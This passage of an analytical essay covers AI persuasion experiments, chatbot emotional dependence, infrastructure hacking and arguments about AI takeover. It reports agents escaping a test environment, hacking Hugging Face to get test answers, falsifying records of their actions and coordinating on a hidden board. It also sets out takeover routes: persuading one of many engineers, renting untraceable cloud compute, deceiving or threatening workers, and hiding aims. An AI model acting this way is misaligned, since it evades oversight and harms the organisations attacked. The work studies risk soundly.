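If the computer in the scenario gets its power from knowing people, its arguments should be much more persuasive when it knows who it is talking to. Experiments so far give little support for this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a person who did not have the details.

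The article originally concluded that GPT-4 also did significantly better with the details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that conclusion because of a calculation error. GPT-4 did do better with the details, but if they made no difference, a gap that large would still occur by chance about 7 times in 100. The experiment was too small to show whether the details helped.

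The much larger British experiments of 2025 tested three ways of using personal information, including training a model on it. The table compares the average gain from these methods with the gains from other changes.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
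| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict what persuades (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |

Lin and colleagues found much the same in Poland. Removing personal tailoring made no significant difference, but telling the chatbots not to use facts cut the gap between them from 9.9 points to about 2. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

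A short list of personal details gives a system little knowledge of a person, however, and nobody has yet run a comparably large test on a system that has read years of someone's private messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, suggests asking which kind of personalisation works best and by how much, since a system that can tailor its message always has more options than one that can't. At present, though, someone who wanted to change minds would gain more from training the system better than from having a file on each voter.

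The AI systems' advantage over human experts seems to come from the amount of material they present. In the 2026 contest, they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to replies of about 50 words and made it wait a minute and a half before each reply, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

### What happens to the truth

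Many of those claims are wrong. In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate overall, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to rely on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with every advantage they tested would shift people's views by 16 points, or 26 points for those initially opposed, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

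The false claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims, but listeners are poor at noticing them. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that their partner had made things up. A company that trained a model only to persuade could therefore deceive many people without meaning to. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts.

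### How long it lasts

In the 2025 British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later, and about a third remained in the American one. The 2026 contest had the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Anyone who wanted to maintain a change in opinion this way would have to keep talking to people.

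### A close election, worked through

Lin and colleagues also asked Americans how they would vote if the election were that day. People who had talked with the Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the Trump chatbot, and 2.2 points less likely to choose Trump. Harris's lead over Trump was 5.3 points larger in the first group than in the second. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each shifted the lead by about 2.6 points.

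Now take an election with 10 million voters, in which one candidate is ahead by half a point, or 50,000 votes. If every voter talked with the trailing candidate's chatbot on the last day and nobody heard from a rival, the lead would shift by 260,000 votes, five times what the candidate needs. Suppose instead that a tenth of voters have the conversation, that it takes place a month earlier so that a third of the effect survives, and that a rival chatbot cancels half of what remains. Then the shift is

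10,000,000 × 0.026 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 4,300 votes

and the candidate still loses. The low reach would have been enough by itself, because a tenth of 260,000 is only 26,000. Even with no rival and no fading, the chatbot would have to reach 19 per cent of all voters. If the conversations took place a month before the vote, it would have to reach 58 per cent. A rival that was equally persuasive and reached as many people would cancel the effect entirely.

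Small shifts can still decide elections. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. The same assumptions would have moved about 2,600 votes there. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close. Suppose the final lead seems equally likely to be anything from 5 points for one candidate to 5 points for the other. A shift of 4,300 votes in 10 million would then change the winner about once in 230 elections. Even the full 2.6 points would raise a candidate's chance of winning only from 50 to 76 per cent. That would be enormous influence for any campaign, but it wouldn't be control, because the candidate would still lose about one election in four.

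### Ordinary use

All these experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday life. The researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and in the election experiments, participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In everyday life, people can change the subject or talk to someone else. Politics also rarely comes up. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent.

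That figure appears in the best test of ordinary use so far. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used the normal assistant and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

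The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) On a yes-or-no question, those shifts would be 21 percentage points and 1 percentage point. Four in ten people in the hidden group never saw the payment mentioned, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to make it come up more often. Those who did see it moved only slightly. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the hidden arguments received over twice as many of them as people with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

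The hidden group was also somewhat more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would be easier to catch. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball, and newspapers soon reported it.

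The same experiment may understate the danger. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their instructions mild and didn't train the model to persuade. The experiment lasted only four weeks, and the participants knew that they were in a study. A small effect also matters more when one system reaches a large part of the population. If half of 10 million voters used the same assistant and it moved one in a hundred of them from "no" to "yes", the lead would change by 100,000 votes, far more than in the calculation above. The estimate of one in a hundred is uncertain, since the data are also compatible with no effect, and Velez and colleagues expect less movement on issues that people already argue about. But hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, mostly in private, where a rival campaign can't see the claims it needs to answer.

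Outsiders can check for such steering by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. A system that only left things out would be harder to detect. Such omission would be closer to Lukes's second dimension of power, and none of these experiments measures it.

### Advice and company

People may also turn to a chatbot for help with their lives and come to prefer it to other people. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that around 25 per cent of people say they use AI for emotional support. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that 12 per cent of American teenagers and more than 20 per cent of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

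Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). Among people whose daily topics were personal, the share choosing an AI rose by nearly 12 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10. Neither share changed much among people with impersonal topics, so familiarity with ChatGPT alone doesn't explain the shift.

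Flattery seems to add to this. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with a chatbot that was neutral, challenged them or kept affirming their views, and the rest had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 55 per cent of people who had tried all three kinds preferred the flattering one, mainly because they felt it understood them.

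Personal knowledge again had a limited effect in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which a chatbot gave 992 people relationship advice over five days. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed.

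These studies come closer to Lukes's third dimension than the political experiments do, because people's preferences about whom to talk to changed. Some of that change may be reasonable. Someone who finds that a chatbot listens well has learned something true about it, and would probably endorse the new preference even after reading the study. More worryingly, users of AI companions (chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner) said in interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) that they felt they had to look after their companions. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. She might well see these requests differently if she learned that they kept her subscribed.

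*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that companies' business models strengthen the pull away from other people, though its most direct evidence is the same 28-day trial. A company that measures how long people stay, adjusts the chatbot and measures again has a working control loop over their time. It may have no goal for their friendships, which change as a side effect. To control what people want, in politics or anything else, it would have to choose what they should want and measure whether their preferences moved that way. These trials don't show that anyone can yet do that reliably, but they do show that a few minutes a day can shift a preference as personal as whom to confide in.

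### When one person is enough

A computer might need to persuade only one person to get a password, a signature or a favourable safety report, far fewer than it would need to sway an election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that a misaligned AI system could try to persuade the people who are meant to check it. Even a message that is unlikely to persuade any particular person can be likely to succeed if only one of many people has to agree. Suppose that 100 engineers can each grant access to a system, and that a message has a 3 per cent chance of convincing any one of them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

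Asking more engineers also increases the computer's risk of being reported. If each engineer who refused had even a 5 per cent chance of reporting the request, somebody would almost certainly have done so by the time all 100 had received it. If access required two engineers whom the computer couldn't choose, the chance of convincing both would be less than one in a thousand.

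## Control over networks and infrastructure

A system that can break into a computer doesn't need two engineers to agree, but breaking in may not give it much control. People say hackers have "taken over" a network to describe anything from reading one mailbox to running a power grid.

### From getting in to staying in

Gaining access means being able to log in to a machine or run programs on it. An intruder may then read what passes through, such as messages and payments, though encryption often hides everything except who is talking to whom. Disrupting a system means stopping it for everyone, which can take very little knowledge. Denying service to chosen people is harder, because the intruder has to tell them apart from everyone else and keep the system working for the rest. Operating the system for one's own ends requires a working control loop. The hardest task is keeping control after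 the owners notice and start changing passwords, unplugging cables and replacing machines.

An attacker can skip some of these steps. Flooding a website with traffic can disrupt it without gaining access to it, and a spy may only want to read messages, sometimes for years. The spy's access can last because, unlike a blackout, it doesn't alert people to look for an intruder.

In December 2015, attackers switched off part of Ukraine's power supply. They had been inside the computer networks of three regional electricity companies for at least six months, learning how the staff worked. On 23 December they used the operators' own controls to open circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that let operators control the substations remotely. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing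 the breakers by hand. The attackers never tried to run the grid themselves, which would have required them to keep control while the staff tried to remove them.

### Hubs

An intruder may not have to break into each company separately if many of them depend on the same hub. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to develop a few large hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. Whoever can direct a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could watch every cell. Whoever directs the hub can also use it as a chokepoint to cut people off.

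Their best-known example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. It doesn't move the money itself, but a bank without it has great difficulty paying anyone abroad. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get SWIFT's records and trace terrorist funding. In March 2012, under pressure from Washington and on the orders of the European Union, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under sanctions. This made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil.

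Both powers worked through the law. SWIFT's staff kept the system running and carried out the orders because governments had authority over them, and Farrell and Newman stress that a state without such authority can't use a hub in this way. Thieves who break in can do much less. In 2016, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh's central bank used its SWIFT connection to order transfers of almost $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed blocked most of the orders, but the thieves got away with $81 million. They had only one member's access, so they couldn't watch other banks' payments or cut anyone off from the network.

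A computer that broke into a hub would, like the thieves, have to hide from the staff or fight them. If governments had put it in charge of the hub, as they put the Machines in charge of the economy in Asimov's stories, the staff would work for it, at least until someone told them to stop.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

AI agents have broken into real organisations without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to see how much they could do. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes how the models escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. The evaluation organisation METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company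 over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI didn't know about.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys), with no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models. The agents disrupted nothing. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that they issued every destructive command in a trial mode, which shows what a command would do without doing it. They also used other people's online accounts to relay traffic and store data, a small case of operating someone else's system for their own ends.

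The agents did not keep their access. In the week it detected the intrusion, Hugging Face removed their foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. But this is weak evidence about a system that was trying to stay. A security specialist quoted by The Next Web pointed out that the agents had no reason to be quiet, since nobody had asked them to be. There were also some signs of the skills that staying would require. Hugging Face found that the channel for directing the attack moved itself between public services. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that METR found agents had falsified some records of their own actions.

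OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models got into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. They used basic techniques, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The newest of the three models stopped when it worked out that its target was real, while the oldest carried on.

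In August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation after the same testing contractor made a similar mistake. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called these incidents the first publicly confirmed attacks that leading AI models had launched on their own against real people and companies. There was at least one more incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took a series of unauthorised actions.

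### Capable AI or careless companies

Security experts disagree about how much ability the AI systems showed in these incidents. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra, who called the security of the test environments "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, attributed the Hugging Face hack to negligence. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings that its training could lead to such an incident. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, was surprised that the companies had not been monitoring their agents in real time.

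Comments by Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, support both sides. In July he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the highest level of autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a cyber operation. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four outside accounts, he said that in several cases access had been left open.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that configuration errors gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access, whereas OpenAI's found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. That took real skill, but the rest of the Hugging Face attack used old techniques, and the specialists who studied it were impressed by the agents' persistence. The agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of which failed. Hugging Face's software detected signs of an attack but didn't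 send an urgent enough alert to get a human involved in time.

The two explanations, carelessness and ability, differ less than they seem to on whether an AI system could gain access to a great many networks, because many organisations leave systems poorly secured and an agent that never tires can try them all. But they lead to different forecasts. If carelessness was the main cause, better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repeats. If ability was, the next models will get past defences that would have stopped these ones. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that the July test measured the most the models could do, not how they behave in normal use. That is reassuring about the products OpenAI sells, but less so about a model whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

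### More flaws and more fixes

AI is also finding software flaws faster than people did. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November by one count, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. It also reports that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4 per cent of the number published, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14. The number exploited can still rise as the share falls, because more flaws are being published. If those percentages held for the full year, attackers would have exploited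 about 900 flaws in 2025 and would exploit at least 1,400 in 2026. Google, which counts only flaws published and exploited in the same period, also found an increase, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, *Google*, 2026).

Software makers know about published flaws and can fix them, so the surge is partly good news. But users remain at risk until they install the fixes. Google's researchers think attackers are using AI to study fixes and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed them yet. Large technology companies can install a fix quickly, but Ortutay reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment plants may take years to update their software and build defences.

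In December 2021, a critical flaw became public in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to keep records of their activity. Attackers were soon scanning the internet for vulnerable computers, and defenders had to race to protect them. The government of Quebec shut down nearly 4,000 websites as a precaution. In July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported that it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for perhaps ten years or longer.

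### "The entire internet"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He bases this warning on the Hugging Face incident in July, and imagines a swarm about as misaligned as the one involved but more capable. The forecast therefore assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent, faster pace and that nobody corrects the misalignment in the meantime. Amodei doesn't say how likely such a swarm is to get loose or how it would proceed.

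A botnet is a group of devices infected with malicious software that lets someone other than their owners control them. 字母榜's Chinese explainer *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) reports that the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and over 600,000 at its peak. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had together infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. That is fewer than one in 6,000 of the around 20 billion devices online.

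Amodei is thus predicting that the swarm would gain access to an enormous number of devices, and the word "persistent" implies that it would keep that access. The damage he mentions would presumably come from disruption, such as flooding websites with traffic from the infected devices. He doesn't claim that a swarm could run a payment system or decide whose electricity stays on. A swarm could infect most of the world's devices and still control very little of what people use them for. A camera in a botnet, for example, usually still shows its owner the front door, because an owner who notices a fault may replace it.

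*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects objections from security specialists. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify calls taking over the whole internet nearly impossible, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies, and she asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel replies that agents would only need to get into a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. He is probably right that agents could cause disruption this way, but it is less convincing that they could keep control, because a supplier that finds an intruder can send every customer a fix, and customers can disconnect from the supplier.

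A second objection is that AI agents need expensive hardware, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run because its victims pay for the electricity. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the most capable models need massive data centres and that very few facilities in the world could host them. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could copy itself to other systems. This counts strongly against a swarm that runs a model on every device, but a botnet can instead use a small program on each device to carry out commands from models in a few data centres.

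People can then use those data centres as a chokepoint against the swarm. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that companies selling access to AI models can watch what the models do and cut them off, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Attackers can avoid this by running open models, which anyone can download, but they still have to pay for the computing. Anthropic has already seen some hackers switch to open models when its safeguards hindered them.

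People can restrain an AI system only if someone is supervising it. OpenAI was running the July models itself and still took days to understand what they were doing. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technology risks, told Ortutay how a system might escape altogether by renting computing power from a cloud company that doesn't know who its customer is. The system would need money, and it would leave bills and electricity use for investigators to find, but cloud companies have many customers and don't examine all of them closely.

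The suppliers' power to refuse service can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' guardrails blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a Chinese open model on its own machines instead. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts well-directed AI systems among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If defenders use such systems, whether a swarm could keep a large botnet would depend on how its models compared with the defenders', and on how many owners of old cameras and unpatched servers gave the defenders access.

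### One bad update

An accident best shows what a single supplier's failure can do. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, crashing about 8.5 million of them. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals, broadcasters and government offices. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Damage in the "hundreds of billions" of dollars, meaning at least $200 billion, would be at least 37 times as much.

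CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download a correction. In many cases someone had to go to the machine, restart it in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong, and nobody was working against it. After six days, the company reported that more than 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again. An attacker with the same reach could have done more harm by erasing data or striking again during the repairs. The outage caused widespread disruption but didn't give anyone control over the affected systems.

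### Switches, gaps and crews

The repairs in 2024, like those in Ukraine in 2015, depended on people who could physically reach the machines. Much equipment also has manual controls. When an attack locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, workers ran some of its plants by hand. A hand-turned valve or a main switch will work whatever commands a computer sends. But manual control is slow and needs staff who remember how to do it, and a company that has automated its plant for twenty years may have few of them left.

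Some operators go further and keep their control systems off the internet, though this doesn't protect them completely. In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built. It had reached the isolated controls of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on removable drives, and damaged about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium. Because the controls were isolated, Stuxnet's makers couldn't watch the plant and adjust their instructions from outside, so they had to put their plan into the program beforehand. A plan fixed in advance can break machines, but it would work poorly for running a factory. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

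Repair crews use phones to find out where to go and payment cards to buy fuel, so an attack on several systems at once would slow them down. They also need spare parts, and replacing a big power transformer can take more than a year. In 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory showed that remote commands alone could wreck a large diesel generator. An intruder who destroyed enough generators and transformers could leave a region without power for far longer than the attackers in Ukraine did, but would then have no working grid to control.

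## Whether control could be kept without human help

Every AI system runs on machines that people build, supply and repair, so one that took control would still need someone or something to do that work. If it wrecked a region's power grid, it would also cut the power to any of its own hardware there.

### Seizing control and keeping it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Such a lead may achieve little if its holder is unwilling to use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it didn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building a bomb of its own. Whether the American lead was decisive depends on whether it is judged by what the country could have done or by what it was willing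 to do.

A system may need only surprise and a brief superiority to seize control, and it could do so without a decisive advantage if its opponents were slow to unite. To keep control, it would need a control loop that works year after year and the supplies to run it. It could defeat every army and still lose control later because it ran out of spare parts.

### A data centre for a year

The most capable models run in data centres, some of which draw as much electricity as a large city. Backup generators typically have fuel for a day or two, after which the site depends on the grid or its own power station. A gas-fired station needs pipelines, compressors and crews to maintain them. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings but has a staff of hundreds. Solar panels with batteries need the least attention.

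Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so its cooling can't stop for long. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London reached 40 degrees Celsius, cooling failures took parts of Google's and Oracle's data centres there offline.

The processors wear out too. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had trained a model on 16,384 processors for 54 days, and that faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times. If each fault had meant a dead processor, the share lost in a year would be

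200/16,384 × 365/54 ≈ 8 per cent

and about two thirds would still work after five years without replacements. That is probably too gloomy about the processors, since some faults clear after a restart. It is too hopeful about the building, where one failed pump or switch can stop thousands of processors at once. Software handled almost all the interruptions, and Meta counted only three that needed significant manual work.

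A system with a large stock of spares might last for years, but it couldn't grow without new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. It prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML buys parts from thousands of suppliers.

### What AI and robots can do

Ordering parts, planning repairs and paying bills are computer work, and AI agents have improved very quickly at such work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, taking 28.9 hours on average. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

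In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects to a passing standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent in November, in results published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

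The index leaves out physical labour and any project that requires dealing with people, and running a power company involves a lot of both. The July results also showed a weakness in using AI to check work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human judges on older models, but it then accepted 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25 per cent. One model had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could detect only by opening the underlying 3D design. AI systems working without people would have to find such mistakes themselves before the mistakes accumulated.

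Other tests of the newest models support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain about this.

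Robots are further behind. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 has controlled physical robots in tasks such as solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap, including some tasks it had not been trained for. It also outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots when tested with a simulated two-armed robot. That is fast progress for a general-purpose model, but replacing a power transformer means moving a machine that can weigh hundreds of tonnes. For data centres, the closest evidence is TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*, which describes trials of robots that restart servers and handle network connections. One worker feared that the robots could take over as much as 80 per cent of the work.

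| Need | What machines do in late 2026 | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Adjust power stations' output from second to second | Supplying fuel, repairing lines, replacing transformers |
| Cooling | Set pumps and fans | Fixing leaks, replacing pumps |
| Working servers | Move jobs away from faulty machines; restart servers, in trials | Most replacement of parts |
| New chips | Help with design; carry wafers around the factory | Building and maintaining factories, refining materials |

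### Paying, deceiving, threatening or waiting

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, suggests how AI systems could get people to do what the systems can't do themselves. They might pay people to rent property and servers for them. They might deceive a company into believing that its servers were doing ordinary work, or threaten its chief executive. This could give them what he calls a headquarters, where people couldn't easily shut them down.

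Paying people is the simplest way for a system to keep its data centres running, because most people who do this work already do it for money and may never meet the owner. But wages are worth having only while banks process them and shops have something to sell, so a system that relied on paid workers would need much of the human economy to keep working.

A system that relied on deception to get human help would have to keep deceiving everyone who could expose it. A technician who thinks the servers belong to an insurance company will keep replacing parts, but an auditor could discover that the company has no policies. If the system used threats instead, a frightened worker who can repair a pump could also break it, so the system would need other people or machines to watch for sabotage. Threatening a city with a blackout would also be difficult if the repair crews the system needed lived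 there.

People working for pay, under a false impression or out of fear can still leave or do the job badly, so the system needs their cooperation. But no one worker would have much power over a system that could find replacements. In 1981, for example, the US government dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers and kept many flights going with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had stayed at work.

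An AI system could wait to take control until robots can do everything. Karnofsky expects businesses to spread AI throughout the economy, perhaps giving it control of robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. The system might therefore have to do little except behave well in the meantime. Waiting is risky because people might discover the system's aims or replace it with a newer model that doesn't share them. The robots would also have to mine and refine their own materials and manufacture their own parts. Otherwise the system would still depend on people to make robots, even if it no longer needed people in data centres.

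### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky thinks AI systems could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. He supposes that they can do whatever a person can do while working remotely, and that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy of it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first such model, in about 2036, could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, buy hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, perhaps until there were billions.

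Dario Amodei added the speed of AI to this argument in January 2026. *'Country of geniuses in a data center'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected a single cluster of computers could run millions of copies of a powerful AI by about 2027, each working faster than any human. He compared powerful AI to a country of 50 million Nobel Prize winners that could build robots or take over connected devices if people wouldn't help it.

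One objection is that AIs doing the work of several hundred million remote workers still couldn't do physical tasks, such as changing a fuse. Thinking faster also saves only the time people now spend thinking. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build, including one year of design and planning. If AI did that year's work instantly, the factory would still take two years.

Karnofsky grants that people could unplug servers, and that if everyone realised what was happening, they could attack the few places where most of the servers are. He replies that the systems would hide their aims until they had a safe site, and that a fairly small site could house a huge number of copies of them. Until then, people and machines already in place would do the physical work. This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems can do nothing without bodies, but it makes the plan depend on secrecy during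 the years when the systems would need the most help from outsiders.

### The argument that intelligence is not power

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, so they would object to counting minds. People today have much the same brains as people ten thousand years ago but are far more powerful because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools, and people can use it to restrain other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

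They also expect all this to take decades. The later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their view that a more capable model affects society only through a long chain of causes, because its benefits and risks arise only when people deploy it. Hospitals and power companies tend to deploy models slowly, for good reasons.

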